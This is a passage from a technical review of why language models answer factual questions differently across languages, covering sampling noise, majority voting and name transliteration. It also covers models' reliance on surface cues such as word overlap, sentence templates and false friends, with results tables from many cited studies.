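or about 92%. If the model always gets the same 70 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 30, an 11-run vote still scores 70%.

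In a mixture of the two cases, voting would raise the score only up to a limit. Suppose the model always gets 15 of 100 questions wrong and has about an 82% chance of getting each of the other 85 right, which again averages 70%. An 11-run vote would then score about 84%, and more runs could never take it above 85%. The gap between that limit and 100% is the share of questions the model gets wrong every time.

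A fixed mistake need not occur in every run. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer will win a majority vote over 11 runs only about 25% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on this question because it favors the more frequent answer.

### Ten answers from five models

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 at the default temperature. One set of questions was ECLeKTic, the Google dataset of facts from single-language Wikipedia articles, which covers 12 languages. The other was about 2,000 MMLU questions with the answer options put into randomly chosen languages. For example, a question in English about the capital of France might offer "Paris" and "Berlin" in English, "Rome" in Korean and "Madrid" in Japanese. This changes the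 form of the question without making its subject more obscure.

Researchers compared how often the model chose each answer letter in the original and mixed-language versions of the MMLU questions. The difference shrank as they averaged more answers. After averaging ten answers, they estimated that about 95% of the questions fitted the flattened pattern.

ECLeKTic answers are free text, so the researchers compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of the answers in the original language and those in all the other languages, then measured the distance between the two averages. They compared this with the typical distance between correct answers in different languages, which isn't zero because the wording differs. With ten answers per language, the distance for about 90% of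 questions was within the range expected for equivalent answers.

They conclude that noise causes most of the gap between languages, and that some of the remaining cases come from faults in the test. In one of these cases, the Chinese translation of a question about a festival called Rock Basement turned the name into something like "Rock Cellar".

But the 90% and 95% are shares of all questions, not of the disagreements. Suppose a model's first answers in the two versions agree on 80 of 100 questions, and its majority answers agree on 95. The estimate would be 95%, yet a quarter of the original disagreements (five of 20) would remain after the vote. The MMLU estimate also counts a disagreement as less than a full one. If the most likely letter in the original version has a probability of 60% there and 30% in the mixed version, where another letter is most likely, the question counts as only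 0.3 of a disagreement. The share of questions with different majority answers must therefore be at least 5% and is probably higher.

Answers can also agree across languages and still be wrong. GPT-5 answered only 64.6% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in the original language. If it gives the same wrong name in Hindi and in Hebrew, the question counts towards the 90%. The estimate therefore covers the extra errors that appear when the language changes, but not mistakes that stay the same across languages.

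### Whether close embeddings mean the same answer

The falling distance on ECLeKTic is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging brings noisy quantities closer together even when a fixed difference remains. Suppose the answers in the original language are always 1992, while those in the query language average 1986 with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between the languages is √(6² + 8.4²), or about 10.3 years, for single answers. For averages of ten answers, it is √(6² + 8.4²/10), or about 6.6 years. The distance falls by about a third, although the fixed difference is still six years. The evidence therefore depends on how low the distance goes, which makes the comparison with correct answers essential.

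That comparison works only if different answers have clearly different embeddings, and two sentences that differ only in the year may have very similar ones. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, the two main directions of variation often reflected mostly the writing system, so they used the third and fourth to show differences in meaning.

Pooling the other languages can also hide consistent errors. Suppose the correct year is 1992, the Hebrew answers centre on 1980 and the Korean ones on 2004. The pooled answers average 1992 and look like random variation around the correct year, even though the answers in each language are consistently wrong.

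About 18% of the questions in ECLeKTic ask for a year. These avoid the difficulty with embeddings because a program can compare the numbers directly. On these questions, accuracy in the query languages rose as the researchers combined more answers. With ten answers combined, the difference from accuracy in the original language was no longer statistically significant in three of the four models for which they plotted it. This is the best evidence for the noise account because it measures whether answers are right. But 18% of a few hundred distinct questions is a small sample, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

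### Confidence in one language and in another

If distributions only flatten, then a model that is sure of an answer in the original language can't be completely unsure of it in another. Piratla and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the most frequent answer. If c is the confidence in the original language and there are m possible answers, they prove that the probability of the same answer in the query language is at least

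1 / [1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c)/c)^γ].

With ten possible answers and a relative scale of 0.5, the first factor is √9 = 3. At a confidence of 0.9, the second factor is √(0.1/0.9) = 1/3, so the guaranteed minimum is 1/(1 + 3 × 1/3) = 0.5. The table gives this and other cases.

| Confidence in the original language | Minimum with 10 possible answers | Minimum with 100 | Value if there is only one rival answer |
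|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The minimum applies when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other answers. In the 0.29 case, the nine other answers would have about 8% each, so a single run would usually give a wrong answer, but the right answer would win a vote over enough runs. A small loss of confidence in the original language can become a large loss of accuracy in the query language even if the model doesn't consistently give the same wrong answer.

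Agreement between the languages was higher for groups of questions that the model answered more confidently in the original language, as the formula predicts. This pattern could also have other explanations. For example, a fact that appears often in the training text may be both easier to recall in its original language and more likely to be in the training text in other languages.

### A temperature of zero

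Setting the temperature to zero can make a model repeat an answer that is further from the truth than the average of ten answers at a higher temperature. In the Kreeda Bharti example, where the right answer is 1992, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time at a temperature of zero. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of plus or minus 8.4 years. The model was also asked when the authorities declared Lake Fucino in Italy drained, which was in 1878. It always answered 1870 at a temperature of zero, compared with 1875 plus or minus 5 years at a temperature of 1.

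This can happen because the software picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model writes a year one digit at a time and has already written "19". The next digit is 8 with a probability of 45% and 9 with a probability of 40%. After an 8, no final digit has more than a 30% chance. After a 9, the final digit is 2 in 90% of cases. The most probable complete answer is 1992, at 36%, but the software picks 8 and produces a year in the 1980s.

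Piratla and colleagues suspect a different cause, namely that text generated at a temperature of zero drifts away from the kind of text the model saw in training. They give only two examples, so the frequency of the problem is unknown. But the examples show that the setting that makes an answer repeatable can also make it wrong. They also show the limits of averaging, since an average of 1991.7 is very close to the truth while any one run may be eight years off. Averaging also doesn't work when the answers are names.

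### Locked knowledge and faulty translation

Earlier work mostly attributed the gap to mistakes that stay the same from run to run. Chua and colleagues (2024), who designed the mixed-language MMLU questions, explained it by knowledge barriers, meaning that a model learns a fact in one language and can't retrieve it in another. The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* supports this. Accuracy on the facts classed as not transferring was 24.4%, slightly below the 26.0% that the researchers use as the baseline for no transfer, so the model seems to have retrieved none of those facts when asked in Persian.

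A third explanation is that the model makes errors when translating internally. Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that models often work out the answer in an internal form close to English and then make errors when converting it to the query language. Lu and colleagues (2025) found errors in converting both the question and the answer, and reduced them by adjusting the model's internal numbers. A model that converts a name wrongly in the same way each time would give the same wrong answer on every run, even though it had found the right one.

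These explanations concern causes, while flattening and shifting describe the resulting pattern of answers, so the two kinds of account may be compatible. For example, a poor internal translation could leave a question vague enough to weaken the right answer without replacing it. The result would still be noise, even though the translation caused it.

The voting results in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) are difficult to explain by noise alone. One of the tests, CLIKE, covers facts that should be available in every language tested, because their subjects have Wikipedia articles in all of them. The researchers had models answer in 13 languages and compared several ways of reaching an answer.

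| Method on CLIKE | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 54.6% |
| One answer after reasoning in the query language | 62.1% |
| Majority vote over 13 such answers | 61.2% |
| Majority vote after reasoning in each of 13 languages | 72.3% |
| At least one right in 13 runs in the query language | 76.1% |
| At least one right when reasoning in each of 13 languages | 86.3% |

A vote over 13 runs gained nothing over a single run, although the right answer appeared at least once for 76.1% of the questions. The right answer must often have been in the minority, because voting should clearly help when it is usually the most frequent answer. Voting over different languages gained ten points, which suggests that the most frequent answer depends on the language in which the model reasons. Language therefore seems to shift the distribution of answers more than it flattens it.

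Diskind and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the vote may have worked badly for other reasons, such as different spellings of a name being counted as different answers. In Hebrew, the vote lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 54.4%, a suspiciously large drop. But a second way of combining the same 13 answers reached only 64.0% overall, so a better procedure might not have changed the results much.

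On ECLeKTic, the right answer appeared in at least one language far more often than voting across languages selected it. A method that gave minority answers a better chance of being chosen did slightly better than a plain majority vote. Diskind and colleagues suggest that only a few languages may trigger the right association for a local fact, so invented answers from the other languages outnumber it. They caution that counting a question as correct if any of many attempts is right also rewards lucky guesses.

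In the best single-run method, the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. This method scored 53.1% on ECLeKTic, compared with 51.0% when the researchers told the model to use the original language. Switching languages in the middle of an answer didn't help because the model kept its first answer in 99% of cases.

### Showing the question in several languages

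Piratla and colleagues also varied the input instead of repeating it, giving the model the question in the query language together with up to five translations and asking for a single answer. None of the translations used the writing system of the original language, so the prompt couldn't reveal a name in its original form.

The table shows the share of questions that each model got right in both the original and the query language, with no translations and with five translations. The last two columns give the researchers' breakdown for two widely written languages, English and Chinese, and two with less text, Hebrew and Indonesian.

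| Model | All languages | Facts from English or Chinese, asked in Hebrew or Indonesian | Facts from Hebrew or Indonesian, asked in the other of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9 → 54.8 | 45.3 → 50.9 | 46.6 → 31.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 → 32.5 | 28.6 → 35.1 | 26.8 → 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 → 55.6 | 43.7 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 → 45.3 | 38.7 → 48.1 | 29.1 → 26.8 |
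| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 23.4 → 30.7 | 8.5 → 12.5 |

Every model improved overall. Piratla and colleagues take this as support for the noise account, by analogy with image recognition, where combining predictions for slightly altered copies of a picture makes the result steadier. But a second version of a question can also help a model that misread the first, which would fit the faulty-translation account. DeepSeek-R1 gained just as much, reaching 36.2, when the researchers had it translate the question into English before answering. That points to trouble with understanding the question as much as to noise. Translating into English first did not improve GPT-5's score (50.1).

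In the last column, contrary to the general trend, extra translations lowered the scores of four of the five models, and GPT-5 lost a third of its correct answers. The group is small, so some of this may be chance, and Piratla and colleagues describe the detailed results as consistent with their overall findings. Still, the method works best for facts from widely written languages and shows little benefit for facts from less widely written ones. It also relied on checked translations, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

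### Names as the weak point

In another experiment, the researchers translated the ECLeKTic questions but left the names in their original form. A Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti, for example, kept the name in Hindi script. This recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that two Gemini 2.0 models had lost when the questions were translated, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The models could evidently process the rest of the question well enough, and mostly failed to connect the name in a new script with the facts they had learned.

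A problem with names could produce either pattern. A model that partly recognises a name might recall the right facts weakly, which would flatten the distribution of answers, while one that doesn't recognise it might fall back on a default guess, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The original spelling may also help by indicating which country or language the question is about, information that Diskind and colleagues found useful in itself.

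The rarity of a name's written form doesn't seem to fully explain the differences between languages. Gemini correctly answered a question about the Indian hill Pavagadh in almost every language, though Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across the dataset, the number of languages in which a name appeared online poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly. The researchers say they don't know why the answers vary more in some languages than in others.

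*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Piratla paper, found a similar weakness in 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each question ten times in each language and measured how much of a model's success rate in the original language carried over. On ECLeKTic, an average of 79% carried over to languages that share a script with the original, and 62% to those that don't. On maths problems and exam questions, which depend less on recognising obscure names, a change of script made little difference.

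Newer models were also clearly better than older ones at carrying over their ability in maths and exams across languages, but not at recalling ECLeKTic facts. Bajpai and colleagues point out that this lack of improvement in recall matters less in practice when a model can search the web. Their averages don't separate errors that vary from run to run from those that recur every time.

### Differences that voting would preserve

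Some answers change predictably with the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model that names Shakespeare when asked a question about literature in English and Cervantes when asked the same question in Spanish, even though it has the information that the user is British. Asking ten times in Spanish would presumably keep producing Cervantes.

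One study measured how well a model's answers to everyday cultural questions agreed across eight languages, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For Qwen2.5 3B, agreement was 0.46 among English, Chinese and Spanish but 0.27 among five languages with less text. For the larger Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 0.63 and 0.57. These questions often have no single right answer, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

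Models' political answers can also change with the language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2, a 62-item political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, running it four times in each language. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order in the political ranking when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. The general pattern held with new translations, but some individual shifts changed direction with the wording, and some of the swaps were between models with similar positions.

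Whether a model guesses can depend on the language. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sentence in which it was unclear who a word referred to. In German, the model left the question open in all three runs, and in Spanish it chose a reading without comment. Three runs of one prompt are very little evidence, but German and Spanish are both familiar languages, so a consistent difference between languages is not by itself a sign that one is unfamiliar.

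### Languages the model hardly knows

The best evidence for the noise account comes from languages that the models already handle well. ECLeKTic covers Chinese, English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and the mixed-language questions used five large European languages. Piratla and colleagues say their analysis may hold only for the languages in their data and others that are well represented in training, and won't apply to languages a model has never seen.

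A vote can recover the right answer only if the model produces it more often than any other. This may well happen for a question in Hebrew about an Indian organisation, where the model handles the language well but has trouble with a name. It is much less likely in Dinka, where current systems translate some sentences into English text on a different subject. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the ten-run experiment in languages such as Dinka and Kanuri, and compare the answers one language at a time.

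## Reliance on surface cues

A model can give the same wrong answer in every run because it responds to a surface cue instead of the meaning of the question. A cue that usually accompanied the right answer in training may not do so in unfamiliar language. The new wording then seems to have caused the error, although the model may have relied on the same cue to answer familiar questions.

### Word overlap in inference tasks

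In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One cue in this task is word overlap, which *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines as

|h ∩ p| / |h|,

or the share of the words in the hypothesis h that also occur in the premise p. If the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", the overlap is 100%. Other known cues are words of negation and the length of the hypothesis.

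McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often three simple rules based on overlap would give the right answer on MNLI, a training set of 392,702 such pairs. Each rule after the first is a special case of the one before it.

| Rule a model might learn | Pairs that fit | Pairs that don't | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made of the premise's words follows from it | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
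| Any unbroken string of its words follows | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it follows | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

A model that answers "entailment" whenever the overlap is complete gets 89% of these pairs right, so fine-tuning reinforces this rule. Only 261 pairs are exceptions, and in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". The model can get these right with a second cue, by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves at most 128 pairs, or about one training example in 3,000, that could teach the model to attend to grammar.

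To test whether models had learnt these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs with complete word overlap. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The rules give the right answer for half of the 30,000 pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The sentences use ordinary words, and most describe people such as doctors, lawyers and actors seeing or helping each other. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they chose verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

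Four models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" to almost every pair in HANS. On pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest was BERT, a Google model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards and scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. It scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

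People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors followed a different pattern from the models' errors. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, and did about equally well on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

Despite its failure, BERT could probably tell a subject from an object, since earlier work had found that it did well on grammatical tasks that require this. But fine-tuning had not taught it to use that ability when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI.

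But a model can also learn a new cue from the correction. In one version, the researchers left out passive premises whose hypothesis does follow but kept many whose hypothesis doesn't. BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind was 0%, apparently because it had learnt to answer "no" to any passive premise.

### A hundred copies of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pre-trained BERT model on the same MNLI examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer that picks the label.

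On MNLI's own test, the copies were almost interchangeable. On HANS pairs where complete overlap is misleading, they were not.

| Accuracy of 100 copies of BERT | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase after the subject ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
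| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies were right on 6,526 and all 100 were wrong on 526. A developer could not have told from the MNLI scores which copy could handle a swapped subject and object. The 0% in the first HANS study is at the bottom of the copies' range, so a different random start might have given a much higher score.

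This is not the variation between runs that sampling causes, because each copy picks its highest-scoring label and so repeats its mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a copy of the model ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. The copies fell into two groups, one that used grammar with some success and one that treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. The two groups occupied separate low-loss regions, or basins, of the parameter space.

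The finding makes it harder to compare models on unfamiliar language. If two models score equally in standard English and one does far worse in a dialect, the cause may be a difference in training data or design, but it could also be chance variation in fine-tuning. Researchers can seldom check, because training 100 copies of a large commercial model would be far too expensive. McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, and they suspect that copies pre-trained separately would differ even more.

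### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Cues can also be more abstract than shared words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions often follow one template and food questions another, a model could learn to choose the subject of its answer from the template. Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive of a subject area d if P(t | d) is much larger than P(t), meaning it is far more common in that area than in the data as a whole.

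Their main experiment created this link on purpose. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database of Wikipedia facts and sorted them by type of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. They gave each type its own sentence pattern. They then fine-tuned models from OLMo-2, an open family, on 21,606 examples, using both the pre-trained and the instruction-tuned versions at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

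After training, a model had to supply the second name when given the first in one of five kinds of sentence. For facts about countries, they were:

- **Exact wording:** "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"
- **Synonyms:** "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to"
- **Antonyms:** "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with"
- **Random words:** "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under"
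- **Paraphrase:** "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" the two names

The first four have the same sequence of parts of speech. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the pattern. The researchers tested each pair of names both within its subject area, using its pattern from training, and across areas, using a pattern from another type of fact. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

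| Share of answers matching the training pair | Within subject area | Across subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A high score here can be a bad sign, because a model that still answers "France" after antonyms or random words have changed the sentence may be ignoring its meaning.

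Scores with exact wording fell by 0.54 when the pattern came from another area. Scores for the other five models fell by between 0.41 and 0.57, so neither larger size nor instruction tuning removed the effect.

Comparing antonyms with paraphrases shows most clearly that form can matter more than meaning. Within a subject area, the smallest instruction-tuned model scored 0.90 on antonyms in the old sentence pattern but only 0.53 on a paraphrase that kept the meaning and changed the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.90 and 0.75, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 and 0.84. Larger models did much better with a new sentence pattern as long as the subject area stayed the same.

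The drop across areas is harder to interpret because the researchers made every sentence a neutral statement that two things are associated, to avoid giving away the type of fact. The model therefore had little besides the pattern to indicate which type of fact to supply. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", a sentence that belonged to facts about what kind of thing something is. It wrote "province", which is a sensible ending, but the researchers counted it as wrong because the training pair was Catalonia and Spain. The experiment shows that models readily learn to link patterns with subjects, but it probably overstates how much this harms answers to ordinary questions, which usually make clear what type of fact is wanted.

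### The same test on existing models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models trained by others, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection that pairs many examples with a fixed set of instruction templates. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows accuracy within and then across subject areas.

| Tweet task | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
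| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |

On an inference task, synonyms again lowered accuracy across areas for OLMo-2 and both GPT models (GPT-4o fell from 0.44 to 0.21), while Llama 4's accuracy hardly changed. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama 4's stable accuracy as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

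The researchers defined "within" and "across" differently in this experiment because they didn't know which templates had accompanied which examples in training and had to infer it from the models' answers. They counted a combination of template and example as within the area if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as across areas if it failed. A model that handles some phrasings better than others, for whatever reason, will therefore do better "within" than "across" when synonyms replace a few words. The gap shows that success with one wording predicts success with a very similar one, but it is weak evidence that the model has tied a sentence pattern to a subject.

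There may also have been very few prompts. Llama's four scores within the area are all multiples of one sixth, and its four scores across areas are multiples of one ninth, as they would be with six and nine prompts. On the inference task, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with random words but only 0.44 with synonyms, which is hard to explain by any kind of cue.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. Some of GPT-4o mini's answers still suggest reliance on surface cues. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", it replied that the attitude of the bulletin was positive, as if the word "not" were missing.

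### Increased or only exposed

When a model follows a surface cue to a wrong answer on unfamiliar wording, it may be relying on the cue more than it does on familiar wording. Or it may rely on the cue equally in both cases, but the reliance is harder to notice on familiar wording because the cue usually leads to the right answer. A fall in accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

To tell whether a model is using a surface cue or the meaning, an experimenter needs two sets of questions in each kind of language, familiar and unfamiliar. In one set the cue and the meaning suggest the same answer, and in the other they conflict. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much the model relies on the cue. The figures below are invented.

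| Accuracy | Cue and meaning agree | Cue and meaning conflict | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 84% |
| Dialect A | 85% | 57% | 28 points | 71% |
| Dialect B | 97% | 45% | 52 points | 71% |

The model's average accuracy is the same in both dialects. In dialect A it makes more errors of every kind, while in dialect B almost all of the extra errors come from relying on the surface cue. Only dialect B has the change in error types that this section covers.

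The HANS results are evidence that the test exposed a reliance on surface cues that the models already had. The HANS sentences contain no rare words, and fine-tuning had finished before the models saw any of them. The same reliance was visible in familiar data. Among the 526 MNLI examples that all 100 copies of BERT got wrong, McCoy and colleagues found pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. In one, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis reverses the two names. MNLI contains few such pairs, so the errors barely affected the score.

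Shaib and colleagues suggest that a model may also rely more on sentence patterns when the meaning is less clear. They infer this from the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, whose performance across subject areas fell by 0.51 with synonyms but only 0.37 with antonyms. Results from the other models give this little support.

| OLMo-2 model | Drop across areas, synonyms | Drop across areas, antonyms | Score within area, random words |
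|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pre-trained | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7B, pre-trained | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 13B, pre-trained | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 13B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The drop was always smaller with antonyms, but the difference was 0.04 or less in four of the six models. It was 0.07 in the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. That model's drop with the exact training wording was also 0.41, so a difference of this size can occur between two clear wordings.

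The inference is also doubtful. The paper treats a large drop across areas as the sign that a model relies on the link between pattern and subject, so a smaller drop with antonyms should mean less reliance on that link. The model's score of 0.56 across areas means it still produced the memorised pair fairly often despite the wrong pattern.

The results with random words are the strongest evidence against an increase in reliance on patterns. Random words destroy all meaning but keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on this pattern when meaning failed should have done well. Instead, every model's score fell to between 0.07 and 0.28. This may be because the antonym sentence about countries keeps "is", "to" and "a" from the original, while the random one keeps only "to". The models may have recognised a familiar arrangement of small words rather than a sequence of parts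 of speech. The antonyms are also an imperfect test of unclear meaning, since to "lack a superficial detachment" from something is, read literally, close to being associated with it.

This evidence doesn't rule out a greater reliance on surface cues in a language that a model barely knows. The model may recognise one word without understanding the sentence, as when Gemini apparently turned a sentence about face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers. But the OLMo-2 experiment covers only English, and nonsense in well-spelt English is unfamiliar in a different way from sensible text in Kanuri.

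### Shared words between languages

*Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found that models carry the overlap rule from one language to another. It concluded that in inference tasks, models mainly transfer such biases from the training data rather than knowledge of language.

The paper also tested pairs of texts in different languages, which share few words, and performance dropped. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, the drop came mainly from real paraphrases that the models failed to recognise. A model therefore gives a positive answer too often when the words overlap completely and too rarely when they do not overlap. Non-standard spelling could also make positive answers too rare within a single language, because a word spelled in an unexpected way no longer matches the same word in the other sentence.

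Translated data make reliance on surface cues hard to measure. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) points out that translating a premise and a hypothesis separately is likely to reduce the word overlap between them, since the translator may choose different words for the same term. Models trained on translated pairs relied less on overlap and negation words than models trained on the originals, but did worse on antonyms and numerical reasoning. If a model makes fewer overlap errors on an Urdu translation of an English test than on the original, the translation may have weakened the cue.

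Another cue is the resemblance between words in two languages, which is usually a good guide to meaning but misleads with false friends. German *Gift* means poison, and *budak* means a child in Malay and a slave in Indonesian. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists 2,806 words that Dutch and English share in both form and meaning, and 511 that they share in form only. A model that assumes the same form has the same meaning would be right for about 85% of these words. This is close to the 89% for complete overlap in MNLI, and a model may rely on either rule because it is usually right.

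Shared forms also help models on balance. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compared bilingual models whose two languages shared all, some or none of their tokens. After fine-tuning on English, the models with no shared tokens did substantially worse in the other language, for every language pair and on both inference and question answering. Even sharing tokens with dissimilar meanings was better than sharing none, although tokens with similar meanings helped more. Removing the cue to prevent errors with false friends would probably make a model worse overall.

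Many models fail on false friends, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) found that most of the models it tested understood them very poorly in most language pairs. Several, including GPT-4o-mini, did better with English and German. Indonesian and Malay were much harder than Indonesian and Tagalog, which the paper attributes to how similar Indonesian and Malay are. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) reports trouble with such words between English and Spanish, French or German, so the problem isn't limited to rare languages. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) reports errors with false friends and loanwords between Arabic and Hebrew.

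The Indonesian result suggests that the most misleading languages may be those that closely resemble a familiar one, because the model can give a dialect word the meaning of the standard word it looks like, which can't happen with a completely foreign word. These studies measure reliance on form in different languages, but they don't settle whether it grows as a language becomes rarer. The language pairs differ in similarity as well as in the amount of text, and similarity alone can make a word's form more misleading.

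### Whether tests on new data find cues

Researchers often check whether a model relies on surface cues by testing it on a dataset from a different source, assuming that a model that does will perform badly there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested that assumption on small models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage. Their main set of models was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and included five of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

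They first measured reliance on five known cues, such as an answer's closeness to words from the question. For each cue, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those that the cue alone would solve and those that it wouldn't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model with 80% accuracy on the first group and 76% on the second has a fall of 5%. They ranked the models by average fall, and then by accuracy on each of five other datasets.

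Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the share of model pairs that both put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders. The rankings agree on about 90% of pairs when τ is 0.81 and about 55% when it is 0.09, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The last column below reports a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the cues.

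| Dataset | τ between accuracy and low reliance on cues | Fall in accuracy without the cue, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (held-out questions) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the five outside datasets, NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, were much worse than additional SQuAD questions for identifying models that rely on cues. The model that scored best on either dataset could have an average reliance on cues 23% greater than that of the most robust model available.

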